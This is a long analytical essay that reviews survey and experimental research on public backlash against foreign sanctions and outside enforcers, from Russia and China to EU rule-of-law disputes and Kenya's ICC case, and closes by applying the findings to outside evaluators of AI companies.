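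Data on how long leaders stay in office are evidence against a rally effect. Nikolay Marinov (2005) found that economic sanctions made a target country's leader 28% more likely to lose power. This does not show that sanctions make leaders unpopular, since a leader can fall because generals or business allies desert him. But if rallies were large and routine, it would be surprising for leaders under sanctions to lose office more often.

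The US tariffs of 2025 seemed to offer a natural test of rallying against foreign pressure in two democracies with good polling. In early January 2025, as Trump threatened heavy tariffs and suggested that Canada should become an American state, polls put Canada's governing Liberal Party more than 20 points behind the Conservatives. On 28 April the Liberals won the election with about 44% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41%. Trump very likely contributed to this reversal.

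It is much harder to work out how much of the Liberals' recovery Trump caused. Justin Trudeau, the unpopular prime minister who was in office when the threats began, did not benefit from them and announced his resignation on 6 January. His successor Mark Carney, a former central banker, took office in March and immediately scrapped the consumer carbon tax, which the Conservatives had spent years attacking. The Conservatives also did better than in 2021, when they won about 34%, while the left-wing New Democrats fell from about 18% to 6%. This looks partly like left-leaning voters uniting behind the candidate they thought best placed to stand up to Trump, rather than the whole country rallying behind its government.

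Brazil is a cleaner case because the president did not change. On 9 July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complained about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president and rival of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Lula's approval in Quaest polls rose from 40% around the beginning of June to 43% in mid-July and 46% in August.

Lula's gain of six points in under three months fits the backfire account, though it is much smaller than George W. Bush's 35-point gain in 2001. But food prices were easing in Brazil over the same months, and there is no obvious similar country without the tariff to compare Brazil with. Trump's complaint also drew attention to Bolsonaro, whom many Brazilians disliked, so some of Lula's gain may have come from the reason for the tariff rather than the tariff itself, as with Crimea.

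### The policy that the outsider wants to change

Pressure seems to have a more consistent effect on opinions about the disputed policy. In 2015 the EU decided to label goods produced in the West Bank so that European shoppers could tell which came from Israeli settlements. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) reports that the decision produced a backlash, with Israelis becoming more supportive of hardline policies and more hostile towards Europe. Seitz and Zazzaro add that this was true of the government's opponents as well as its supporters.

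A label does most Israelis no material harm, so if it can still provoke a backlash, narrow targeting may protect an outsider less than the Russian evidence suggests. But timing again makes the cause hard to identify, because a wave of stabbings had begun in Israel some weeks before the EU's decision and could have hardened opinion by itself.

Grossman and colleagues also ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Israelis were likely to support concessions only under a comprehensive boycott by a country they saw as a key strategic ally, which the researchers consider very unlikely. This fits Terman's argument that people take criticism from friends more seriously, but it also suggests that even pressure from a friend has little effect unless the penalty is very severe.

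Research on China finds resistance to American demands on a more technical issue, the exchange rate. For years US politicians accused China of keeping its currency artificially cheap to help its exporters. In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020) examined how threats over the currency affected public support for changing the policy, and concluded that economic coercion can reduce it. Their possible explanations included that threats change what people see as their own interests and that threats make people more conscious of their nationality. Exchange rates are not an obvious source of national pride, so this is some evidence that foreign pressure can make people feel patriotic about a policy that would otherwise seem dull.

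In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three online survey experiments in China, each with about 3,000 people. Respondents said what China should do with its trade barriers on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) through 5 (leave them alone) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some first read that the United States had recently raised its own barriers.

| Survey | Mean without the reminder | Change with the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
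|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The effect was much the same in April 2019, when the two governments seemed close to a deal; that summer, when the trade war was at its most tense; and in 2021, when Joe Biden was president. It also made little difference whether the text described the tariffs as aimed at China in particular or at all major trading partners. A similar survey of 1,216 people in Argentina in December 2019, just after Trump announced higher tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium, found that reminders of foreign protectionism reduced support for open trade there too.

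Between the first two Chinese surveys, support for open trade also fell by about two points among people who had read no reminder. In May 2019 the United States had raised its tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports from 10% to 25% and put the telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The fall was about three times as large as the effect of the reminder, perhaps because a real escalation affects people more than a sentence in a questionnaire. But each survey had a different group of volunteers, recruited through a crowdsourcing website. Steinberg and Tan adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, but acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they could not measure.

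They also considered whether state propaganda explained the results. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote far more about trade during the summer survey than during the other surveys, yet the reminder had a similar effect each time. People who followed the news closely did not generally react more strongly. This kind of reaction does not seem to require a fresh media campaign, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that leaders have to prompt it. The results are weaker evidence about propaganda in general, because everyone in the sample had grown up with Chinese schools and media.

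It is debatable whether any of this is a rally. Someone who wants to answer a tariff with a tariff may simply think retaliation is fair or that it will improve China's bargaining position. Steinberg and Tan call this direct reciprocity and estimate that it explains only a small part of the effect. Most of the effect was a turn against trade in general, including trade with countries that had done nothing to China. They attribute this to generalised reciprocity, the tendency of people treated badly by one party to become less cooperative with everyone.

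The same thing happened with technology. In both 2019 surveys, Steinberg and Tan reminded some respondents of US restrictions on high-technology products, and these respondents were much less likely than others to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. If opinion about AI works similarly, American restrictions could make it harder for a European evaluator to win public acceptance in China, even if Europe had imposed no restrictions. This is a guess, because cooperating with a foreign firm may bring a country profit, unlike submitting to a foreign inspector.

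Backlash may be weaker when people see restraint as keeping their own country's promise. In the summer of 2019, some respondents read about the US barriers and also learned that raising tariffs in return would break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which China belongs. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of people who read only about the barriers, which reversed more than half of the loss. An AI company's published safety commitments might have a similar effect on its staff, though a company can rewrite its commitments more easily than a state can leave the WTO.

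### When the pressure raises household bills

Surveys about hypothetical or distant sanctions cannot show how people react when sanctions cost them money. The gas disputes between Russia and Ukraine provide more direct evidence. After the Orange Revolution of 2004 brought a pro-Western government to power in Ukraine, Russia demanded much higher prices for its gas. On 1 January 2006, state-controlled Gazprom cut off supplies. The cut lasted only days, but gas prices more than doubled that month and mostly kept rising through 2007. Russia called this an ordinary commercial dispute, but Seitz and Zazzaro treat it as a sanction because Russia suspended normal trade and had political aims.

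The data come from a survey of the same Ukrainians in 2004 and 2007, with usable answers from 4,897 people. The researchers compared people whose homes had central gas or heating, which made it hard to switch fuels or use less, with people who heated their homes in other ways. Among those who had not favoured Western-style democracy in 2004, 21% of people with central gas favoured it by 2007, compared with 8.5% of people without it. After adjusting for differences such as age, region and town size, the researchers estimated that exposure through central gas raised support for Western-style democracy by 13.3 percentage points, and exposure through central heating by 7.6. The corresponding estimates for support for a market economy were 12.1 and 8.9 points.

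If these estimates are right, Russia's pressure pushed the people it hurt most towards the policies Russia opposed. But the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, a standard comparison of how far opinion moved in the two groups gives a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction for views on democracy, at −4.6 points. The effect for views on the market economy is −1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

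Seitz and Zazzaro report this and give a reasonable explanation. People with central heating were already more pro-Western in 2004, and someone who already prefers Western-style democracy cannot move further towards it on a yes-or-no measure. Seitz and Zazzaro therefore used a matching method and, as a check, looked separately at people who were not pro-Western at the start.

The check also has a problem. Suppose that 40% of people in a city and 15% in a village usually give pro-Western answers, but that individuals often change their answers from one interview to the next. Among people who did not give a pro-Western answer in 2004, more of the city-dwellers will give one in 2007, even if gas prices never change. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect people returning to their usual answers. The matching method accounts for the size of a person's town, but town size is only a rough guide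 to what her neighbours think. The Ukrainian study is suggestive rather than decisive, although it is unusual in measuring the effects of a real cost over several years.

The study also provides no evidence about support for leaders. The survey asked people how they would vote, but half the answers were missing in 2004 and 40% in 2007, and the parties had changed between those years. The researchers use "rally" to mean a change in people's preferred political and economic system. A Ukrainian could have moved towards preferring a Western system because of the gas dispute and still blamed President Viktor Yushchenko for her heating bill.

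### Turning against the outsider's values

Sanctions that aim to promote democracy or human rights might reduce support for those values. The Arab Barometer, a series of opinion surveys across the Arab world, asked people between 2010 and 2019 how suitable democracy was for their country on a scale of 1 to 10. Researchers combined the answers with records of sanctions and estimated that support was between 2.2 and 3.6 points lower where foreigners had imposed sanctions to promote democracy or human rights. Support was not lower in countries under sanctions with other purposes, and if anything it was higher. The researchers argue that people who want to defend their country turn against whatever goal foreigners give as their reason for interfering.

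An effect of up to 3.6 points on a 10-point scale is very large, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Before any adjustment, average support was only slightly lower in the countries under such sanctions, so almost all of the effect comes from the statistical model. The analysis covered only four of these countries (Egypt, Lebanon, Libya and Yemen) after excluding Sudan, which split in two in 2011. Libya and Yemen both had civil wars in this period, and people living through one might well have decided that democracy did not suit their country for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

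The researchers tried to deal with this by using each country's record of voting with the United States at the United Nations. Countries that vote with Washington are less likely to face sanctions, and the method assumes that their voting record has no other connection with what their citizens think of democracy. That assumption is doubtful, because a government that opposes the United States may also teach its citizens to distrust American ideas.

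Research on sanctions found a larger backlash in countries with more patriotic content in schools and the media. That content did not increase sharply after the sanctions began, and in Libya and Yemen it declined. If the finding holds, years of patriotic teaching may matter more than a leader's response to a particular sanction.

*Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (Liou, 2024) reports an experiment in India, which avoids the problem of comparing very different countries. Liou gave respondents competing accounts of human rights sanctions. The foreign government presented the sanctions as a defence of human rights, while India's government described them as an attack on its sovereignty and interests. People who read both accounts became less supportive of human rights and less sympathetic to anti-government protesters.

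This resembles blame shifting, with the government's reply overcoming the accusation. But the accusation and the reply came together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reply alone. Liou found that feeling threatened by the sanctioning country was an important link between the sanctions and the change in attitudes. He did not randomly assign that feeling, so it could be a result of people's hostility rather than its cause. The outcome is troubling for outsiders who hope to help local critics, because the protesters lost sympathy.

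### Hostility to the outsider, and who feels it

In Russia, the sanctions changed opinion about the United States more clearly than opinion about the Kremlin. In November 2016, support for the United States averaged 2.10 out of 5 among respondents who were not reminded of the US sanctions, and 1.92 among those whom Frye reminded first. The drop in January was similar, at 0.20 points, according to his article for the political science site Good Authority, *Are sanctions pushing Russians to 'rally around the flag'?* (2017). These changes are small, but support was already so low that it could not fall much further.

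The drop was concentrated among Putin's supporters. After a reminder of the sanctions, Russians who were sceptical of him thought no worse of the United States or the EU, but they did think worse of their own government. A national average can therefore show no change even when the reminder shifts the two groups' views in different directions.

Foreign interference in elections shows the pattern more clearly, because the outsider openly favours one side. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks gave Americans descriptions of foreign attempts to influence a US election. Respondents were more likely to condemn the interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign country had helped the other party than when it had helped their own. Most still rejected a military response. Americans in these experiments did not unite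 against the foreign country, even though election interference is about as direct an attack on national independence as a country can make without violence.

In *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections* (2012), Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov describe a survey experiment they ran in Lebanon after the 2009 election, in which the United States and Iran had backed opposing camps. Messages in which a foreign power took sides made Lebanese voters more divided over relations with that power. Lebanon's parties have long had foreign patrons, so voters there may find it easier than most to see an outsider as an ally.

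Both studies concern attempts to choose a government, which are much more partisan than an inspection of an AI company. But an inspection could become partisan if one US party championed a developer and the other wanted to restrain it. A foreign regulator's fine might then anger one party's supporters and please the other's. A poll showing no average change would be misleading because the two reactions had cancelled out, as in the Russian averages.

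### Which effects recur, and how long they last

Few of these studies measured all the reactions that matter, so the gaps in the table below are as important as the entries. A dash means there is no result to report.

| Case | Support for the leader or government | Support for what the outsider wanted | View of the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, reminders of sanctions (Frye) | No clear change | – | Worse |
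| Israel, EU labelling (Grossman and colleagues) | – | Lower | Worse |
| China, US currency threats (Gueorguiev and colleagues) | – | Lower | – |
| China, US trade barriers (Steinberg and Tan) | – | Lower | More desire to retaliate |
| Ukraine, gas dispute (Seitz and Zazzaro) | Too many missing answers | Lower, but only after adjustment | Less support for union with Russia |
| India, human rights sanctions (Liou) | – | Lower | A source of threat |
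| Brazil, US tariff of 2025 | Higher, cause uncertain | – | – |

Hostility to the outsider is the most consistent reaction. Researchers found some form of it wherever they looked, including in Russia, where they found no rally behind the leadership. Opposition to the outsider's demand is almost as consistent, but each study measured it differently, and wanting to retaliate over tariffs is different from losing faith in human rights. Increased support for the leader is the least certain reaction. The best experiment found no clear change, and the apparent gains in Canada and Brazil have other plausible explanations.

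Hostility may look consistent partly because it is easy to express. People can tell an interviewer that they dislike a foreign government without admitting any mistake, whereas changing their opinion of their own president may mean admitting that they were wrong. Studies that find a backlash may also be easier to publish than studies that find none.

Little is known about how long any of these effects last. The experiments recorded answers given minutes after a reminder. In January 2017 Frye told some respondents that many experts expected Trump to weaken the sanctions, and their support for the United States was 0.31 points higher than among people who were told nothing. He took this as a sign that the hostility would fade if the sanctions were eased. But the statement also mentioned Trump, whom many Russians then expected to be friendly, so the higher support may have been a response to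 him.

Other evidence suggests that opinion can stay hardened as long as the pressure continues. Chinese support for open trade was still low in the spring of 2021, almost two years after the escalation of May 2019, but the tariffs were still in force and the pandemic had since disrupted trade. The Ukrainian survey found the shift in opinion more than a year after the gas was cut off, when prices were still high. Researchers would have to interview the same people again after the sanctions ended to find out whether resentment outlasts the pressure.

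## Whether domestic complainants and independent experts reduce backlash

If hostility to the outsider is the most consistent reaction to foreign pressure, an enforcer could let domestic complainants or independent experts make the accusation. A government can easily tell voters that Brussels misunderstands their country, but it would struggle to say that about the voters' own neighbours. Independent experts may also be harder to attack because they impose no penalty. Schlipphak, Meiners and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in *When are governmental blaming strategies effective?*, a survey experiment that varied the source of an accusation and the government's reply.

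### The experiment in six countries

In September and October 2020, the polling company Kantar surveyed about 12,000 people online for the research project RECONNECT, with 2,000 each in Germany, France, Spain, Denmark, Poland and Hungary. The survey used quotas rather than a random sample. Respondents imagined that the EU had accused their country of breaking EU rules on democracy and the rule of law, that their government had defended its actions, and that the country might now face sanctions.

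The researchers randomly varied the basis for the EU's claim and the government's defence in this story. The story either gave no basis for the claim or said it rested on a complaint by a group of the respondent's fellow citizens, an assessment by an independent expert committee, or an assessment by the European Commission. The story either didn't say what the government's defence was, or said that the government accused the EU of illegitimately interfering in domestic affairs, or said that it presented its actions as necessary to protect people from the coronavirus. About 1,000 people read each of the 12 resulting versions.

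All respondents then rated how severely the EU should sanction their country, from 1 (no sanctions) to 6 (severe sanctions). Blaming the EU lowered support for sanctions by about 0.1 point, or 2% of the scale's range. The drop was larger when the Commission made the accusation, but not statistically significant when citizens or experts did. Schlipphak and colleagues conclude that blame shifting fails against citizens and experts.

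Claims from citizens and experts also won more support for sanctions, whichever defence the government used. The researchers treat this as a side result, but it may be more useful to an enforcer than the main one. An enforcer mostly wants people to accept its decision, and they can become more willing to do so even if blame shifting works as well as before.

In every version of the experiment, the EU made the claim and would have imposed the sanctions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an enforcer citing a source, which is a smaller change than handing the case to someone else. It also measured support for sanctions rather than for the government, so the drop of 0.1 is not strictly a rally effect.

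Citing the pandemic as a defence reduced support for sanctions more than blaming the EU did. Many respondents were living under emergency rules in autumn 2020 and may have thought the pandemic a good reason. A government can therefore do better by answering the charge than by attacking the accuser, and changing the accuser would not obviously protect an enforcer against this kind of answer. An AI company might similarly do better by explaining why it released a model early than by questioning an evaluator's motives.

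Schlipphak and colleagues expected blame shifting to work best on people who trusted their government. They had no direct measure of trust, so they compared respondents most likely to vote for a governing party with everyone else. Contrary to their prediction, the effect was significant among the other respondents but not among government supporters. One possible reason is that government supporters were already much more opposed to sanctions, so the government's reply had less room to change their opinions.

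Blaming the EU had no significant effect in Poland and Hungary, the two countries whose governments had blamed it for years. The researchers suggest that people there already had the government's reply in mind when they heard an accusation, so reading it again changed nothing. In the same two countries, respondents who had not read the blaming reply accepted sanctions more readily when the text named the Commission as the source. This result fits poorly with the view that the Commission is simply a bad accuser. Party support mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. Government and opposition supporters in the two countries differed by more than a point, at least ten times the average effect of blaming the EU.

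### How much the experiment can establish

The experiment was rather small for testing the claim that citizens and experts stop blame shifting, because the claim depends on comparing one effect with another. The calculations below assume that answers had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is plausible on a six-point scale because answers spread evenly over all six points would have a standard deviation of 1.71.

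The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. With 1,000 people in each version, the standard error of a difference between two versions is

$$1.6\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}}\approx 0.07.$$

An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. For a single accuser, the estimated effect of blaming the EU has to reach about 0.14 points, so an estimate of 0.10 would not be significant. If the researchers combine all four accusers, each defence has about 4,000 readers, the standard error falls to 0.036, and an estimate of 0.10 is clearly significant. They can therefore detect a small average effect of blaming the EU, but are much less able to tell which accusers it occurs with.

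To find out whether citizens weaken blame shifting, the researchers have to subtract the effect of blaming when citizens complain from its effect when the text names no source. This is called an interaction. It involves four versions of the story, and its standard error is

$$1.6\times\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{1000}}\approx 0.10.$$

Suppose that blaming the EU lowers support by 0.15 points when the text names no source and by 0.05 when citizens complain. The first effect is just significant and the second is not. The difference between them is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the second effect runs from a drop of 0.19 to a rise of 0.09, so it includes both zero and a drop as large as the first effect. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern (2006) warned against concluding that two effects differ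 because only one is significant, in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

Even if citizen complaints eliminated an effect of 0.10, an experiment of this size would detect the change only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 8,000 people in each of the four versions. With the same data, the researchers could run a better test by combining the citizen and expert versions and comparing them with the other two, instead of comparing one accuser at a time. That would reduce the standard error of the interaction to about 0.07.

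Schlipphak and colleagues tested the interaction in their appendix, where they also compared the means directly. They don't report the result of that test in the article, and argue instead from the effect being significant with some accusers and not with others. The pattern is mildly encouraging, since the effect was weaker with both accusers they expected to weaken it and stronger with the Commission. But it doesn't justify the claim that blame shifting becomes "ineffective".

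The same caution applies to the results by country and party. Poland and Hungary together had only about 333 readers for each version, so the standard error for any one accuser there is about 0.12. The experiment would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.10 in those countries, even if no reader had heard the government's reply before.

The evidence is stronger for the increase in support when the accuser is a citizen or expert. Estimating it does not require an interaction, and the researchers can combine the three defences, which gives about 3,000 readers for each accuser and a standard error of about 0.04.

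### Other evidence from Poland and Hungary

A later study, *In defense of international sanctions* by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, supports this simpler result. It used a conjoint experiment, run in March 2023 with 2,000 people in each of Hungary and Poland and repeated in Bulgaria. Respondents saw five pairs of scenarios in which the EU might cut their country's funding. The scenarios varied in the charge, the number of EU governments in favour, the position of the domestic opposition, the basis of the accusation, the government's rights in the process, and the size of the cut.

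In both Hungary and Poland, respondents preferred sanctions based on complaints by domestic civil society groups to sanctions based on a Commission report. It made no difference whether the Commission had reported on every member state or only on theirs. Results for the sources of support were almost identical in Bulgaria, which had not been through years of argument about EU sanctions. With ten scenarios per person, each basis for sanctions appeared about 6,700 times in each country, so this study could detect much smaller differences than the six-country experiment. But it included no government reply, so it cannot show whether a domestic complaint makes blame shifting less effective.

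More outside support did not always make sanctions more popular. Respondents liked sanctions best when 20 of the 27 EU governments backed them and least when 25 did. Blauberger and colleagues suggest that people may have felt their country was being cornered. If so, an enforcer that collects more foreign endorsements can make its sanctions less popular.

They also asked whom people blamed for the sanctions. Among supporters of the governing parties, 56% blamed the EU in both Hungary and Poland. Among people who supported neither side, only 8% in Hungary and 11% in Poland blamed the EU alone, while 54% and 47% blamed their own government. By 2023, at least, the governments' story seems to have convinced mainly their own voters. This weakens the explanation that blaming had no effect in 2020 because the whole public already believed that story.

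Few people may know who made an accusation. In 2021, the EU began fining Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over judicial independence. *When the rule of law is at stake, many people support sanctions*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, describes a Leiden University team's survey of 1,200 Poles in July 2022. Only 48% said they had heard of the case and knew enough about it, and only 34% chose the right fine from four options. People who don't know that a fine exists are unlikely to know whose complaint led to it.

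Average support for the sanctions was nevertheless 4.4 out of 7. The team gave respondents one of several arguments, and only the argument that judicial independence was very popular in Poland clearly made the sanctions seem more legitimate. *Enforcement and public opinion*, the journal article on the survey, reports that arguments about whether the procedure had been fair made no difference. The effect of the popularity argument suggests that domestic support for a demand can matter even without a formal complaint, perhaps because learning of it corrects the confusion about majority opinion that Galtung described in Rhodesia. But the information had more effect on people whose party and identity already inclined them towards the EU, so it may have strengthened agreement more than it won over opponents.

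There may also have been little backlash for domestic complainants or independent experts to prevent. In *Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU*, Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues (2023) studied Polish public opinion and found that EU action neither turned people against anti-democratic practices nor rallied them behind their government.

The accused also has to choose to shift the blame. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) argue in the *Conclusion* to their book that citizens notice when leaders criticise an international organisation. But leaders do so less than one might expect. In *Perfect Scapegoats?*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024) collected more than 800 statements about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by heads of government in seven countries that had borrowed from it. The leaders defended the IMF more often than they blamed it, and were more likely to defend it when they needed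 its help. An AI company that needs an evaluator's approval to sell to a government has a similar reason to avoid criticising the evaluator.

Voters may also punish a government for giving an outsider control in the first place. For *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) asked 1,724 people in Germany about a hypothetical taxpayer-funded bank bailout. The governing parties lost between 12% and 18% of their support after the bailout, and they lost more if the EU had dominated bank supervision. The researchers acknowledge that Germany was an unlikely place to find successful blame shifting, and a bank failure is different from an accusation.

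### Election monitors and the meaning of "independent"

The expert committee in the six-country experiment was hypothetical. The text called it independent, and respondents had no reason to doubt this because the committee had no members, funders or nationality. Real experts have to convince people that they are independent, and research on election monitors is a better guide to how they do it.

Election monitors are outsiders who watch an election and report whether it was fair. In *Who's There?* (2018), Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather argue that monitors make an election more credible to local people only if those people think the monitors are unbiased and able to detect fraud. A neutral but incompetent team may miss a stuffed ballot box, and people may assume that a skilled but partisan team would keep quiet about one.

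A large, nationally representative survey experiment in Tunisia varied which election monitors people heard about. Hearing about the Arab League's monitors increased the election's credibility the most, although international critics regarded the League's monitoring as poor. Tunisians saw its monitors as relatively capable and relatively unbiased.

This is good news for an overseer that comes from a familiar region or shares a language with the public. But the monitors whom local people trust most may not be the best at finding fraud. An AI company could take advantage of this by hiring an evaluator whom the public likes but whose tests are weak. The experiment was also about confidence in an election rather than acceptance of a penalty, and people may hold an accuser to a stricter standard than an observer.

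### The International Criminal Court in Kenya

Kenya is a hard case for both remedies, because the accusations there came from domestic and expert sources, and the accused still won power by attacking the International Criminal Court (ICC). Violence after the disputed presidential election of December 2007 killed more than 1,100 people. A commission led by the Kenyan judge Philip Waki, with two foreign members, investigated the violence and recommended a special tribunal in Kenya. It also put the names of the main suspects in a sealed envelope for the ICC, in case Kenya failed to act.

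Parliament voted down the tribunal in February 2009. Some members who opposed it said they preferred The Hague because they expected a Kenyan court to protect the powerful. The mediator Kofi Annan passed the envelope to the ICC that July, and in December 2010 the prosecutor named six suspects. Two of them, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were leading politicians from opposite sides in 2007. They formed an alliance, presented the case as foreign interference, and won the presidency and deputy presidency in March 2013. That October, Kenyatta told African leaders that the court had become "the toy of declining imperial powers".

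According to the theory behind the six-country experiment, the Waki commission should have made this much harder. It did not, possibly because Kenyans no longer had the accusation's domestic origin in mind. By 2013 they had spent more than two years listening to a foreign prosecutor discuss hearings in a foreign city, and the judge who had started the process was no longer prominent. Survey respondents, by contrast, answer within a minute of reading that the complaint came from their fellow citizens.

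The election is weaker evidence than it looks that the country rallied against the ICC. Kenyatta won 50.07% of the vote, barely enough to avoid a second round, and his main opponent, Raila Odinga, won about 43%. Kenyatta and Ruto brought together the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups whose votes might have won the election without any backlash against the ICC. The charges probably gave the two men a reason to cooperate, which is different from voters rallying against an outsider.

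The cases also collapsed. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, and the judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016. The prosecutor said witnesses had been bribed and intimidated, and the court issued arrest warrants for Kenyans it suspected of corrupting them. An accusation may be more believable when it comes from inside the country, but the people who can prove it then live where the accused can pressure them.

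Kenyatta later faced an entirely domestic challenge. International observers had broadly approved of the August 2017 election, which he won, but Odinga challenged the result and Kenya's Supreme Court annulled it. Kenyatta called the judges crooks but accepted the decision, and the country voted again within two months. He attacked the court even though it was domestic, but he could not argue that foreigners were interfering. The comparison with the ICC is loose, since a repeat election that he expected to win threatened Kenyatta much less than a prison sentence.

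### The price that domestic allies pay

When an enforcer relies on domestic allies, some of the hostility shifts to them. On 15 November 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution criticising the Polish government's treatment of the courts, and six Polish members from the opposition Civic Platform voted for it. Ten days later, nationalist demonstrators in Katowice hung portraits of the six from mock gallows. In Kenya, supporters of Kenyatta and Ruto called the civil society groups that backed the International Criminal Court the "evil society".

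Governments can also use the law against domestic groups. In 2017, Hungary passed an act requiring non-profit groups that received more than a certain amount of foreign money to register and describe themselves as foreign-supported. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020. Hungary later set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which in 2024 began investigating the local branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Such measures make a domestic group's complaints less valuable, because a group that takes foreign money no longer looks entirely domestic.

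Opposition parties seem to take these risks into account. In *Playing the international card*, Koblischke and Winzen analysed speeches by Polish members of the European Parliament. Calls for EU involvement became more prominent as democracy eroded further, and they came from progressive and smaller parties. Centrists and the leading opposition party focused on domestic issues or said nothing. This is consistent with the idea that the party most likely to govern has the most to lose from looking disloyal.

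That silence can hurt the enforcer. In the 2023 conjoint experiment, Poles were most favourable to sanctions when the opposition endorsed them, and Hungarians were least favourable when the opposition was divided. The endorsement mattered mainly to opposition supporters and people who supported neither side. Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker (2026) conclude in the published version, *International sanctions and domestic backlash*, that the opposition's support seems to matter as much as fair procedure. They had argued in the working paper that a rally could be self-fulfilling if opposition politicians keep quiet because they expect sanctions to be unpopular, and sanctions are then unpopular because nobody defends them.

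Allies may face less danger than they fear. Poland's governing party spent years portraying Donald Tusk, the Civic Platform leader and a former president of the European Council, as a servant of foreign interests. In October 2023 Tusk campaigned on a promise to recover Poland's frozen EU money, and his party and its partners won a majority. The result shows that a party can survive the accusation, but not that siding with Brussels won votes, because inflation, abortion and eight years of one-party rule also influenced the election.

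An employee of an AI company is in a weaker position than a party leader because she has no voters to protect her, and her employer controls her job and her access to the evidence. An oversight body that wants complaints from inside a company would therefore need to protect the employees who make them, or it would hear mostly from former employees.

### A complaint route for citizens

Schlipphak and Treib propose a watchdog, separate from the European Commission, that would collect and assess citizens' complaints about damage to democracy or the rule of law. The EU would consider a penalty only after the watchdog had found a violation.

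Europe already has something similar in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints from individuals against their own governments. In one prominent British case, having a domestic complainant did little to protect the court from backlash. John Hirst, a British prisoner, complained that the law denied him the vote, and in 2005 the court ruled that the blanket ban violated his rights. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban, and much of the debate was about whether a court in Strasbourg should overrule Parliament.

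He had also been convicted of manslaughter, which made him easy to dismiss. The six-country experiment described the complainants only as "a group of" the country's citizens, so respondents could imagine people like themselves. Real complainants are more likely to be campaigners, judges who have lost their posts, or members of an unpopular minority, so the complaint route may be least effective for those who most need it.

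A government could also claim, sometimes correctly, that its opponents had organised the complaints. A watchdog would need a way to distinguish a real pattern from a campaign of identical letters. The more strictly it filters complaints, the more its own judgement matters, and citizens would again have to trust that it is capable and unbiased.

### A commission of experts

The political scientist Jan-Werner Müller argued for an expert body in *Should the EU Protect Democracy and the Rule of Law inside Member States?* (2015), which he called the Copenhagen Commission after the democratic conditions countries must meet to join the EU. It would continuously monitor all member states, warn when one began to dismantle democracy, and be able to trigger limited penalties, such as a cut in EU funds.

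Independent experts can help an accused government as well as its accusers. In 2000, three experts gave the 14 governments a respectable way to end their measures against Austria. A body that sometimes clears a government has a better claim to be neutral, which may make its critical findings harder to dismiss.

But a government can still ignore experts. In December 2015 the Polish government asked the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, to assess its changes to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. The panel reported in March 2016 that the changes endangered the rule of law. Even though the government had invited the experts and they could not punish it, it still refused to publish a ruling in which the tribunal had struck down the changes. The European Commission later used the panel's opinion in its own case against Poland. The opinion improved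 the Commission's evidence, but the Polish government continued to complain about interference.

The power to trigger penalties would also weaken the panel's main advantage. In the experiment, the experts only assessed the facts, and the EU decided on sanctions. If a finding by the Copenhagen Commission automatically cost a country money, its members would take part in enforcement, and an accused government would have good reason to question who had appointed them. Without that power, governments could ignore its reports. The strictest EU procedure against a member state requires all the others to agree that the state has seriously violated the EU's values, so a single friendly government can protect it regardless of what the experts find.

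Schlipphak and colleagues want to combine the two ideas in an independent authority that bases its findings on citizens' complaints. The experts could filter out frivolous complaints, and the complainants could show that the concern is local. But their experiment tested citizens and experts separately, so it cannot show whether people would trust the combination more than either one alone. An accused government might also be able to discredit the combined body by discrediting only the experts or only the complainants.

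## How AI companies, their staff and their critics respond to outside oversight

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He named METR as a suitable evaluator, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Within ten days, critics had accused METR of depending on Anthropic's money, following a globalist agenda and helping to build a new censorship bureaucracy.

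In the European disputes, the accused government attacked its accuser. In this case, the company had invited the inspector, and the attacks came from people who distrusted both. An oversight body can therefore lose public trust even when the company it inspects doesn't try to shift blame.

### Falling behind China

A common political objection to AI rules is that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. OpenAI made this argument to the White House in March 2025, warning that the US lead was narrow and asking for federal protection from burdensome state laws.

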